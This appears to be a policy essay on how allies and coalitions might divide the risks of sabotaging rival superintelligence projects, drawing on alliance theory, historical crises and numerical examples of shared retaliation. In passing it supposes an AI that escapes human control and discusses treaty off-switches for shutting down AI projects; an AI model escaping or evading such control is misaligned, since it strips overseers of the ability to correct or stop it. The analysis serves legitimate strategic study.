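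Allies could also be drawn in because they host American bases or intelligence facilities. Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, is a joint ground station for American satellites that detect missile launches and intercept signals. During the Cold War, Australian officials recognized that the Soviet Union might target it with nuclear weapons. If the United States used the same satellites to watch Chinese AI projects and choose targets for an attack, China would have a reason to disable Pine Gap, even if Australia opposed the attack.

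The top rung of the escalation ladder includes threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI, and some of these could belong to allies. In 2017 the South Korean conglomerate Lotte gave up a golf course so that the United States could install a missile defense battery there. Washington and Seoul said the system was for defense against North Korea, but China objected that its radar could see into Chinese territory. Chinese authorities then closed dozens of Lotte supermarkets, mostly citing fire safety, and Chinese tour groups stopped visiting South Korea. A government could use similar economic pressure to punish a rival's ally for helping to sabotage an AI project.

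Finally, an ally that escaped the first exchange might then be obliged to help a partner that had not. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, calls the formal obligation to defend an ally after an armed attack the "collective defence duty" and asks when a state is justified in breaching it. NATO members have invoked theirs once, after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and many of them later fought in Afghanistan.

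Whether NATO allies are drawn in could depend heavily on where the retaliation occurs, because the alliance's mutual defense clause covers attacks in Europe and North America. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project and China responded by bombing a data center in Virginia, the clause would probably apply. It would not apply if China instead bombed the American base on Guam, in the western Pacific.

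Even in Virginia's case, each member would take only such action "as it deems necessary." A government that thought Washington had started the conflict could argue that China was defending itself, or send a token force. It would then have to worry about how the United States would treat it the next time it needed protection.

### A strike on Taiwanese chip plants

An attack on Taiwan could raise several of these problems at once. Suppose China's leaders believe an American company is close to an intelligence recursion. They fire missiles at the plants in Taiwan that make most of the company's chips, rather than bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed country. How much this slowed the project would depend on the timing, but the political consequences would be immediate.

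The attack would hit Taiwan, although China's immediate quarrel would be with the United States. Beijing might call it a limited operation on territory it considers its own. Taiwanese commanders would have only minutes to judge whether the missiles were the start of an invasion, and they would find it hard to believe a warning that the attack was only about AI.

The effects of losing the chips would spread much further. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips in the United States but rely on Taiwan to make them. South Korean firms produce the fast memory that AI processors need, and would sell less of it if fewer processors were made. Carmakers and phone companies in Japan and Europe would run short of parts, as would many factories in China. Governments with no view on superintelligence would then have an economic reason to care about it.

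Several governments would also have to decide whether to fight or help others to do so:

| Government | Existing commitment | Immediate decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Its own defense | Hit back at the mainland, or hold fire and seek help |
| United States | No defense treaty with Taiwan since 1980, but a law that treats an attack on it as a matter of grave concern | Fight China, retaliate in some smaller way, or negotiate |
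| Japan | A treaty with the United States, which has large bases there | Allow combat missions from the bases, and possibly join them |
| Philippines | A treaty with the United States, which can use bases near Taiwan | Open those bases or keep them out of the war |
| South Korea | A treaty with the United States, which keeps troops there against North Korea | Accept the departure of some American forces, or object |

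Japan could quickly face a severe form of this dilemma. Peh and colleagues recount that in the late 1950s, its security treaty gave it no say over what the United States did from bases on Japanese soil. Since 1960, the two governments have had an understanding that the United States will consult Japan before launching combat operations from those bases. Japan therefore has a formal say, but refusing could wreck the alliance that protects it, while agreeing would give China a reason to strike the bases. Such a strike would bring Japan into the war even if it had wanted to stay out.

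Whether this would count as entrapment depends on how Japan sees its interests. Many Japanese leaders regard Taiwan's security as vital to their country, so Japan might choose to fight to stop an invasion of Taiwan. Those leaders might feel differently about a war that began because an American company tried to automate AI research.

Covert sabotage might leave everyone unsure whether an attack had happened. In August 2018 a computer virus halted production at several plants owned by TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. The company traced the infection to a mistake in installing software. If a similar shutdown happened during an AI crisis, officials might spend weeks establishing the cause, and allies would have a good excuse for not acting in the meantime.

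The United States could reduce its dependence on Taiwan by making more chips at home, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. China would then gain less by bombing Taiwanese plants, because American developers could get chips elsewhere. But Washington would also have less reason to defend the island. This suggests that moving chip production could make Taiwan a less useful target in an AI conflict, while making the United States more likely to abandon it in other conflicts.

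Taiwan's friends could also threaten its chip factories. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip industry if China invaded, to make the island less worth taking. If Chinese forces were about to capture the factories during a race to superintelligence, an American government might want the factories destroyed whether or not Taiwan agreed.

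### When a smaller ally strikes first

Weak states sometimes draw strong ones into a conflict on purpose. *How to entrap your protector* describes "classic entrapment," in which a state that cannot defeat a dangerous enemy puts itself in a position where it is likely to lose. Its protector is reluctant to fight but finds it too embarrassing or damaging to stand by.

The main example is the Ottoman Empire in 1853. Britain wanted a compromise with Russia, and no treaty required it to fight. The Ottomans repeatedly appeared willing to settle and then escalated, and each step left Britain more committed. In November the Russian navy destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope, on the Black Sea. The British press was furious that a fleet sent to protect the Ottomans had done nothing, and Britain went to war a few months later. Historians can still argue about how much of this the Ottomans planned.

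By this account, the strategy works best when the protector's commitment is informal and the weaker state controls something vital to the protector. An informal promise lacks the clear limits that a treaty can set on when help is due. Taiwan fits both conditions because it has no defense treaty with the United States and makes most of the chips that American AI depends on.

Taiwan might also have more reason than the United States to attack a Chinese AI project, since it would probably be among the first places a dominant China tried to take over. It could start with a cyberattack, which recent progress in AI hacking has made easier, and ask for American help if China retaliated. There is no evidence that Taiwan plans to do this.

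A more recent case involved an attack on a weapons program. Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, and within about ten days the United States joined in by striking three Iranian nuclear sites. Experts doubted that Israel could destroy one of them, Fordow, without American bombs because it was so deep inside a mountain. But the United States had itself long wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, so it is doubtful that Israel entrapped it in Kim's sense.

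China could also be drawn into a conflict by its ally. It has a mutual defense treaty with North Korea, whose hackers have stolen billions of dollars. If those hackers damaged a training run at an American AI laboratory, the United States might suspect that China had ordered the attack. China would then have to choose between disowning North Korea and defending an attack it had not wanted.

### A settlement over an ally's head

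Allies also have reason to fear that the great powers will make peace without them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American nuclear missiles from Turkey as part of a deal to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. He did not consult the Turkish government. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro, who was furious.

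Snyder argues that two dominant powers can conciliate each other more easily than the great powers could before 1914, because they need to worry less about losing allies. MAIM would give the United States and China many things to bargain over, including red lines, inspections and limits on compute. Some of the concessions could involve other countries' industries. For example, Washington might offer to keep frontier data centers out of Japan or to let China buy more Dutch chipmaking machines.

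Such a settlement could still make allies safer. The missiles in Turkey were nearly obsolete and would have been early targets in a nuclear war, so little was lost by removing them. An ally that gave up a data center in return for a lower risk of war might also benefit. But a government that learned of the deal afterward would have good reason to wonder what else its patron might trade away.

### Fear of the patron's own project

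Superintelligence could undermine an assumption of the usual alliance dilemma, which is that a patron's strength protects its allies even if they worry about how the patron will use it. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that if a state started an intelligence recursion, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern.

An alliance with the United States would not protect Britain from an American AI that had escaped human control, and if Washington kept control, Britain would depend on its goodwill. In response, Forethought's plan advises middle powers, among other measures, to support American foreign policy diplomatically and militarily, so that Washington has a reason to keep them strong. By Snyder's reasoning, that would reduce the risk of abandonment but increase the risk of entrapment. It could also help the United States reach the position its allies fear.

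Allies that wanted to slow their patron's AI development could do so quietly by delaying exports of chipmaking equipment or withholding permits for new data centers. A host country could also cut off a data center's electricity. These measures would have some of the same effect as sabotage without an attack.

An ally that shared China's fears might hope that Chinese sabotage of an American project would succeed. It could then be obliged to defend the United States against an attack it had privately welcomed. Its leaders could hardly admit this in public, and Washington and Beijing would have trouble predicting what the ally would do.

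### How often do alliances drag states into war?

The historical record gives some comfort, at least to the United States. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict over a 65-year period beginning in 1948, when the country signed its first peacetime alliance. For each one, he asked how far formal alliance commitments had driven American involvement. The United States had more than 60 allies during this period, but Beckley found only five apparent cases of entanglement:

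- the Taiwan Strait crisis that began in 1954
- the Vietnam War
- the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96
- the intervention in Bosnia
- the intervention in Kosovo

He considers even these far from clear-cut, because the United States had other reasons to get involved, limited its support, or restrained the parties. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a security commitment, restrained an ally from attacking someone else, or both. Because he looked only at conflicts, he could not count the crises that alliances had kept peaceful. He blames American overreach mostly on the country's own habit of exaggerating threats and defining its interests too broadly.

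A later review of the research, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), reached a fairly similar conclusion. It found that scholars had not identified any war in which an ally, emboldened by an American commitment, had entrapped the United States. But it concluded that entanglement had contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and in two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. Its list overlaps with Beckley's only on Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait, which shows how much these findings depend on judgments about why a government went to war. Taiwan's appearance on both lists is also a little worrying.

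Critics have pointed out that a low count can include a very destructive war. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner, who called Vietnam "a pretty big exception" to Beckley's finding. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in that war. If disputes over superintelligence could lead to nuclear war, even one exception in 65 years would be too many.

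A more basic problem is that Beckley studied whether allies drag the United States into conflicts. In a conflict over AI, the United States would probably be one of the main parties, and its allies would be at greater risk of being dragged in. His findings offer them little reassurance, since he reports that American officials were often the leading advocates of intervention and "cajoled reluctant allies to join the fight."

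He also concentrated on formal alliances. The United States can protect itself by wording treaties carefully, and Priebe and colleagues report that it has done so when it thought an ally might be reckless. It has no such treaty with Taiwan, so it has no agreement on when it may stay out.

A fast-moving crisis could weaken the other safeguards. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 lasted months, which gave Australia, Canada and New Zealand time to press Washington to make the Chinese Nationalists withdraw from disputed islands near the mainland. If the United States had only a few weeks to stop an intelligence recursion, its allies would have much less time to object. An ally could still refuse at short notice to send troops, but one that hosts a data center or a base may already have been attacked.

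South Korea's experience is probably a better guide for these allies than Beckley's cases. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, a preventive attack much like the strikes that MAIM might require. North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul, and South Korea's president strongly opposed the idea. The crisis ended in negotiations after former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang.

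Peh and colleagues studied that crisis and two later ones between the United States and North Korea. They argue that a weak ally can restrain its patron by consulting it, seeking support from other countries and offering the adversary inducements to negotiate, while showing that it remains loyal. South Korea could do this because it knew that the United States was considering military action. An ally that learned of an American cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory only when China retaliated would have lost its best chance to restrain the United States.

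## How a coalition could divide the risks

Allies would face fewer unpleasant surprises if they agreed in advance who would act against a dangerous AI project and who would bear the consequences. The published plans for coalitions against superintelligence cover red lines and penalties in far more detail than how members would share the burdens of enforcing them. Most of the reasoning about those burdens therefore has to come from general alliance theory, which was developed without this case in mind.

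### Why members would leave the work to others

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated an alliance's defense as a collective good. A good is collective if nobody can practically exclude those who did not pay for it, or if supplying it to one more member costs little or nothing. Stopping a dangerous AI project meets both tests. If Britain disabled a project that was about to escape human control, Brazil would be as safe as Britain even if it had not helped.

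Olson and Zeckhauser illustrated the problem with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Both pay the same price for weapons, but Big Atlantis values them more. On its own, each would keep buying weapons until another was worth less to it than the price. Once they are allies, each country's forces also protect the other. In the simplest version of the model, Big Atlantis buys what it would have bought anyway. That is already more than Little Atlantis would have wanted, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The alliance also ends up with too little defense, because neither country considers what its weapons are worth to the other.

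NATO's budgets fitted the theory fairly well. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7%, and across 14 members the larger economies tended to spend larger shares. Portugal spent 7.7% despite its small economy, but part of that paid for its own war against an independence movement in Angola. Zeckhauser later pointed to a similar pattern in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, where Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately large production cuts to keep the price up.

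Other research gives reasons for doubt. *Free-riding in alliances* points out that large countries may spend more because they have wider interests, rather than because small allies leave them to pay. Statecraft Lab (2021) summarizes work by Josh Alley, who found that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a patron may also choose to carry more of the burden to avoid the risks of pressing its allies.

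These doubts probably matter less for sabotage than for ordinary armies. A country can use its army for many purposes, but wrecking a data center abroad helps it mainly by removing a threat, and removes that threat for everyone else too.

Sabotage also differs from an army in how members' efforts combine. *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances* (Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler, 1994) compares simple addition of efforts with two alternatives. In a "best shot" alliance, safety depends on the most effective member, and in a "weakest link" alliance, it depends on the least effective. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) gives the example of intelligence agencies hunting terrorists, where one agency that uncovers a plot solves the problem for all of them. Stopping an AI project looks much the same, because if one member's hackers can do it,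 the others lose nothing by having none and have little reason to pay for any.

The University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances* models the choice as a game between two countries. Neutralizing a shared threat brings each country a benefit *B* and has a total cost *C*. If *B* is greater than *C*, either country would act alone if it had to, though each would prefer the other to go first. If *B* is between *C*/2 and *C*, both would gain by splitting the cost, but neither acts because each does better by leaving the work to the other.

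### What members would have to divide

A coalition against dangerous AI would have four burdens to divide: paying for the ability to act, carrying out the act, suffering retaliation, and taking the blame if the intelligence was wrong.

Capability is the easiest to share because it mostly costs money. NATO members negotiated what percentage each would pay for common pipelines and supply depots, and smaller members paid more relative to their income, the reverse of the pattern in their other spending. Around 1960, Norway's share of these costs was about seven times as large, relative to its national income, as the American share. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that a member with a fixed percentage pays only part of the price of each additional depot, so it has less reason to stop early. The smaller members also got many of the facilities on their own soil. Hacking units similarly benefit the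 governments that build them, which can use them for ordinary spying, and many governments would build them without a coalition.

Few coalition members would have the hackers or long-range missiles to carry out an attack. The member that attacks would reveal some of its methods and might lose agents. It makes sense to choose a member that the adversary would hesitate to retaliate against. According to the plan for pooled compute, France could strike an American data center as a last resort without provoking a nuclear reply, because it could respond with its own nuclear weapons. But those weapons would not necessarily deter an attack on France's partners.

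Retaliation could reach members through bases, data centers, suppliers or treaties, and it need not fall on the country that attacked.

When a coalition hits the wrong target, the member that made the mistake tends to get the blame. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had picked the target, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply agency. NATO had 19 members, but the United States paid China $28 million for the building and a further $4.5 million for the victims. A coalition that destroyed a harmless Chinese data center would owe much more compensation and lose much more trust.

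Sharing the blame could also make members less careful. If ten governments approve an attack, each leader can later say that the other nine agreed. Their agreement may be a weak check against mistakes, because all ten may have relied on the same American satellite images or the same informant.

### An attack worth making that nobody makes

An invented example shows how free-riding could stop a coalition from acting. A successful attack on a dangerous project would be worth 10 units to a large member and 4 to each of two small ones, and retaliation would do 12 units of harm. The example leaves out the resources needed for the attack itself.

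| Member | Gain from success | Result if it acts and suffers alone | Share of retaliation if costs follow benefits | Result with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large member | 10 | −2 | 6.67 | +3.33 |
| First small member | 4 | −8 | 2.67 | +1.33 |
| Second small member | 4 | −8 | 2.67 | +1.33 |

No member will act alone, although the three together would gain 18 and lose only 12. If they divide the retaliation in proportion to what each gains, every member gains more than it loses. Olson and Zeckhauser likewise concluded that an alliance provides the right amount of a collective good only if its members split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to how much each benefits from it.

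The attack is less attractive if the project might be harmless, because the members would then gain nothing and still suffer retaliation. It is worthwhile for the group only if the chance of such a mistake is below one in three. If the members would also lose 6 units through compensation and reduced trust after a mistaken attack, the chance would have to be below one in four.

The shares in the table also depend on members being able to spread the harm as they like, but the adversary may aim all 12 units at one small member. That member would gain 4 from the attack and lose 12, so it would need 8 in compensation to break even and 9.33 to be as well off as under the agreed shares.

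The other two members could afford this because they have gained 14 between them. But they keep those gains whether or not they pay, and the injured member no longer has an attack it can withhold to make them pay. A small country that foresees this will want the money set aside before it agrees to anything.

### Lives and territory

Coalition members can compensate one another for lost trade, and perhaps for a ruined power station, but they cannot share deaths or occupied land. In the 1991 Gulf War, foreign governments covered most of the American bill of about $61 billion. Germany and Japan contributed some $16 billion of that and sent no combat troops against Iraq. Their payments greatly reduced the cost to American taxpayers but not the danger to the soldiers who fought.

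Some losses are also too large for any fund to cover. A big country that loses one port can use others, while a small country might have only one. A promise to rebuild the capital will do little to reassure a government that expects to fall if missiles hit the city.

The adversary decides where to retaliate, and it has no reason to follow the coalition's formula for dividing the risks. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel in 1991, although Israel was not in the coalition attacking Iraq. Saddam Hussein hoped that Israel would strike back and that the coalition's Arab members would then leave. The United States sent missile defenses and persuaded Israel not to retaliate.

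A country whose AI project had come under attack could use the same tactic. It might target the member with the weakest air defenses, one whose government was close to losing power, or a neighbor that had taken no part. It could also choose tariffs on one member's exports, which might divide a coalition more effectively than missiles, since missiles could unite it. If the country could inflict 20 units of harm instead of 12, the three members in the example would lose overall, and no way of dividing the losses could make the attack worthwhile.

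### How the same shares could entrap members

An agreement that gets members to act against a serious danger can also pull them into a conflict over a lesser one. Suppose stopping a new project is worth 8 units to the large member but only 1 to each of the small ones, and retaliation would again do 12 units of harm.

Without an agreement, the large member would lose 4 by acting, so it would leave the project alone. Under the shares agreed for the earlier case, it would bear only 6.67 of the losses from retaliation and come out 1.33 ahead. Each small member would bear 2.67 in return for a benefit of 1, a net loss of 1.67, and the group would lose 2 overall. The large member has reason to attack only because its partners would suffer part of the retaliation. This comes close to Tongfi Kim's definition of entrapment.

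Fixed shares can also block a good decision. If stopping a project were worth 6 to the large member and 5 to each small one, the group would gain 4, but the large member would lose 0.67 and might refuse to take part.

Both problems would disappear if members recalculated their shares for every attack. If each member's share of the burden is proportional to its benefit, no member can gain from an attack while others lose. In the case worth 8, 1 and 1, the large member would have to bear 9.6 of the 12 for a benefit of 8, so it would no longer want the attack. But members would have to reveal how much each attack is worth to them. Olson and Zeckhauser define benefits by the countries' own preferences and assume that those preferences are known. In a real negotiation, each government would benefit from claiming that the project hardly worried it, and nobody could prove otherwise.

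If every member had a veto, the small ones could block the attack they did not want. But any member could also block a badly needed attack until the others offered it better terms, and weeks of bargaining might use up all the time available. Majority voting would let the two small members block an attack that only the large one wanted, but it would also let them approve one at the large one's expense. If success were worth 3 to each member, the small members would each gain 0.33 under the fixed shares and could outvote the large one, which would lose 3.67.

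### Funds, pledges and joint operations

A compensation fund would be the most direct way to help a member that suffers far more than its share. A partial precedent is the aid that the United States organized in 1990 for Turkey, Egypt and Jordan, whose economies suffered from the sanctions on Iraq. Turkish leaders complained for years that the aid fell well short of the country's losses. A fund that members paid into beforehand would be more convincing than a promise of aid, particularly if an injured country could draw on it without a new vote.

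A shared fund works best when its members don't know which of them will need it. Olson and Zeckhauser describe an alliance as a form of insurance, in which countries agree to defend one another without knowing which of them an enemy will attack. In a conflict over AI, members could often guess who the targets would be. A country that hosts American bases or makes chipmaking machines would expect to be a target and would want generous terms, while a distant member might see little reason to pay.

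A fund would not prevent entrapment and could make it more likely, since a government takes more risks when others pay for the consequences. One solution is to make the member that wants the attack bear more than its proportional share. Suppose the large member in the example had to bear 8 of the 12 units and each small member 2. The attack worth 10 units to the large member and 4 to each small one would then leave every member 2 units better off. The attack worth 8 to the large member and 1 to each small one would leave the large member no better off, so it would have no reason to attack.

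Mutual defense pledges could prevent retaliation, which would be much better than compensating a member for it afterward. But the usual kind of pledge might not protect a member that provoked the attack. The Triple Alliance of 1882 obliged Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy to help a member that two or more great powers attacked, provided it had not directly provoked them. In 1914 Italy stayed neutral on the grounds that Austria-Hungary was the aggressor. A coalition that sabotages an AI project has plainly provoked its adversary, so its pledge would have to cover retaliation for sabotage explicitly. Such a pledge would reassure the member chosen to act, but it would also be the obligation most likely to entrap the other members.

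The pledge would also have to be binding. Under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances. The law firm White & Case (2026) describes the consultations promised in the memorandum as ambiguous and not legally binding, and says they proved ineffective when Russia violated Ukraine's territory in 2014 and 2022.

Even a sincere ally may be unable to help. ChinaMed's *The Chinese Debate on the Mecca Agreement*, which describes how Chinese experts see a new Middle Eastern security pact, quotes one commentator who asked how American forces could protect their host countries when they could not protect their own bases.

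If members carried out the attack together, the adversary would find it harder to treat one of them as solely responsible. Each member could also refuse to take part by withdrawing its personnel. Several NATO countries provide crews for a shared fleet of surveillance aircraft, and in March 2011 Germany withdrew its crew members from the Mediterranean instead of taking part in the Libya campaign. Being able to withdraw protects members from entrapment, but it brings back the danger of inaction if a member with an essential job withdraws.

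A larger coalition would also find it harder to keep a planned attack secret. If each member had an independent 5% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% with three members and about 40% with ten. A coalition could reduce this risk by telling only the members taking part. The others would then share the retaliation for an attack they had not known about, much as South Korea would if its patron struck without warning it.

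### Off-switches and agreed triggers

Off-switches that the owner of an AI project has agreed to install look like the most promising remedy for inaction. A government that had accepted such a switch by treaty, and could also shut down its rivals' projects, would have a weaker case for retaliating if they shut down its own. If this reduced the damage from retaliation in the example from 12 units to 3, any of the three members would gain by acting alone, and they would hardly need to share the damage.

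Making shutdowns easier could also lead the coalition to order ones that do more harm than good. The project's owner would be a member, so its losses should count too. The three members that wanted a shutdown would together gain 15 units after losses from retaliation, but if the owner lost 20, the coalition as a whole would be 5 units worse off. A voting threshold could prevent some of these shutdowns. A bigger limitation is that the switch works only on projects whose owners agreed to it and have not since disabled it. A government secretly seeking dominance would be the least likely to have a working switch.

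Agreed triggers are meant mainly to protect allies from entrapment. If members owed one another help only in response to specified conduct, such as unsupervised AI research above a certain amount of compute, the large member could not oblige its partners to help it act against every project it disliked.

*Article XII*, a draft provision for the treaty that MIRI's researchers favor, would set limits on protective actions. States would need credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty. They could skip sanctions and other peaceful measures only in emergencies. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The attacker would publish a statement naming the activities it had targeted and the conditions under which it would stop.

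The draft would also have an executive council review each attack afterward. If the council found the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, the case could go to the treaty's disputes procedure. This would give members some reason to check their evidence. But the provision sets up no fund for the victims of a mistake or for a member that suffers retaliation.

It also leaves the decision to attack with individual states. One member could act in what it considered an emergency, and its partners would learn the council's opinion only after the adversary had hit back. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but that promise would not bind a country outside the treaty.

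A coalition has to decide whether a trigger permits members to act or obliges them to. Permission limits entrapment but lets each member wait for others to act. An obligation addresses that problem but commits members to a conflict whose circumstances they cannot foresee. A reasonable compromise would oblige every member to contribute money once a trigger had clearly occurred, but let each decide whether to use force or lend its territory. Members that chose to use their missiles or lend their bases would still face most of the physical danger.

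The agreement would work only if leaders were prepared to enforce it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, but suggests that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. That seems more likely for the United States and China than for a small ally, which may have no frontier AI to give up and much more to fear from retaliation. The paper also notes that in a world with more independent powers, the United States and China might no longer be able to get their allies to join them.

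### Would members really absorb the retaliation?

The middle-power proposal for preventing superintelligence assumes that members would bear any retaliation together. One commenter objected that the United States could instead pressure them one at a time to leave the coalition.

This problem appears serious in the three-member example. A small member that stays gains 1.33. If it leaves and the other two still act, it gets the full benefit of 4 and suffers no retaliation, even before the United States offers it anything. The remaining two could split the retaliation as 8.57 and 3.43 and still come out slightly ahead. But if the other small member also left, the large one would lose 2 by acting alone, so it would give up. Each small member therefore has a reason to leave before the other does.

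One of the proposal's co-authors agreed that this was a good point and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. But threats to punish defectors are not always believable. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that an alliance usually loses by driving a member out, especially if that member then falls under the enemy's influence. A coalition that expelled the Netherlands would lose control of the most important chipmaking machines.

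The co-author put more weight on conviction, and thought it would be hard to tempt away leaders who expected American dominance, even at best, to effectively dismantle their country.

The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Suppose staying places a burden of 2.67 on a small member. If it values success at 4, it should stay only if its departure has more than a two-in-three chance of making the effort fail. If it values success at 40, a chance of one in 15 is enough. Strong conviction therefore makes members much less willing to gamble on the others carrying on without them, although it does not remove the temptation to let others bear the burden.

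This also has some historical support. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that the usual imbalance might vanish in an all-out war, when countries want all the defense they can get. Britain did not relax its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States added strength to the Allied side. MIRI also draws a comparison with the Second World War, which cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output at its peak, though it expects preventing superintelligence to cost far less. But the members of an AI coalition that felt the least urgency would be the easiest to detach.

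The same commenter doubted that economic pressure would work if superintelligence seemed only two to five years away. The co-author expected the coalition to need at least some of its harsher measures. Severe economic penalties might slow the American and Chinese projects enough to give middle powers time to prepare a more serious military deterrent, which the co-author thought had a good chance of working. In that case, members would have to endure retaliation for the sanctions before the deterrent was ready.

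Another commenter suspected that many middle powers would prefer to arm themselves. Powerful weapons, and systems that would retaliate even after the government had been destroyed, are probably much cheaper than a frontier AI industry. Coalition members also give up some independence, particularly if they commit to defend one another. A government that mainly feared losing its sovereignty might therefore see its own deterrent as the simpler choice. Davidson similarly recommends that middle powers maintain the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as leverage and not for use.

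A national deterrent avoids much of the free-riding problem, because the country that pays for it gets most of the protection. Its owner also doesn't have to join anyone else's war. But nuclear weapons could not deter an AI that had escaped human control, and they would not stop a superpower from building such an AI unless their owner was prepared to threaten war over it. If many countries took this route, more governments could start a nuclear war by mistake.

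Some countries might build their own forces and also join a coalition. Olson and Zeckhauser found that alliances can work better when members have private reasons to arm, because the forces they build for themselves also strengthen the group. French nuclear weapons could make France a safer choice to carry out a coalition's attack, but they would also give the adversary a reason to retaliate against a member without nuclear weapons instead.
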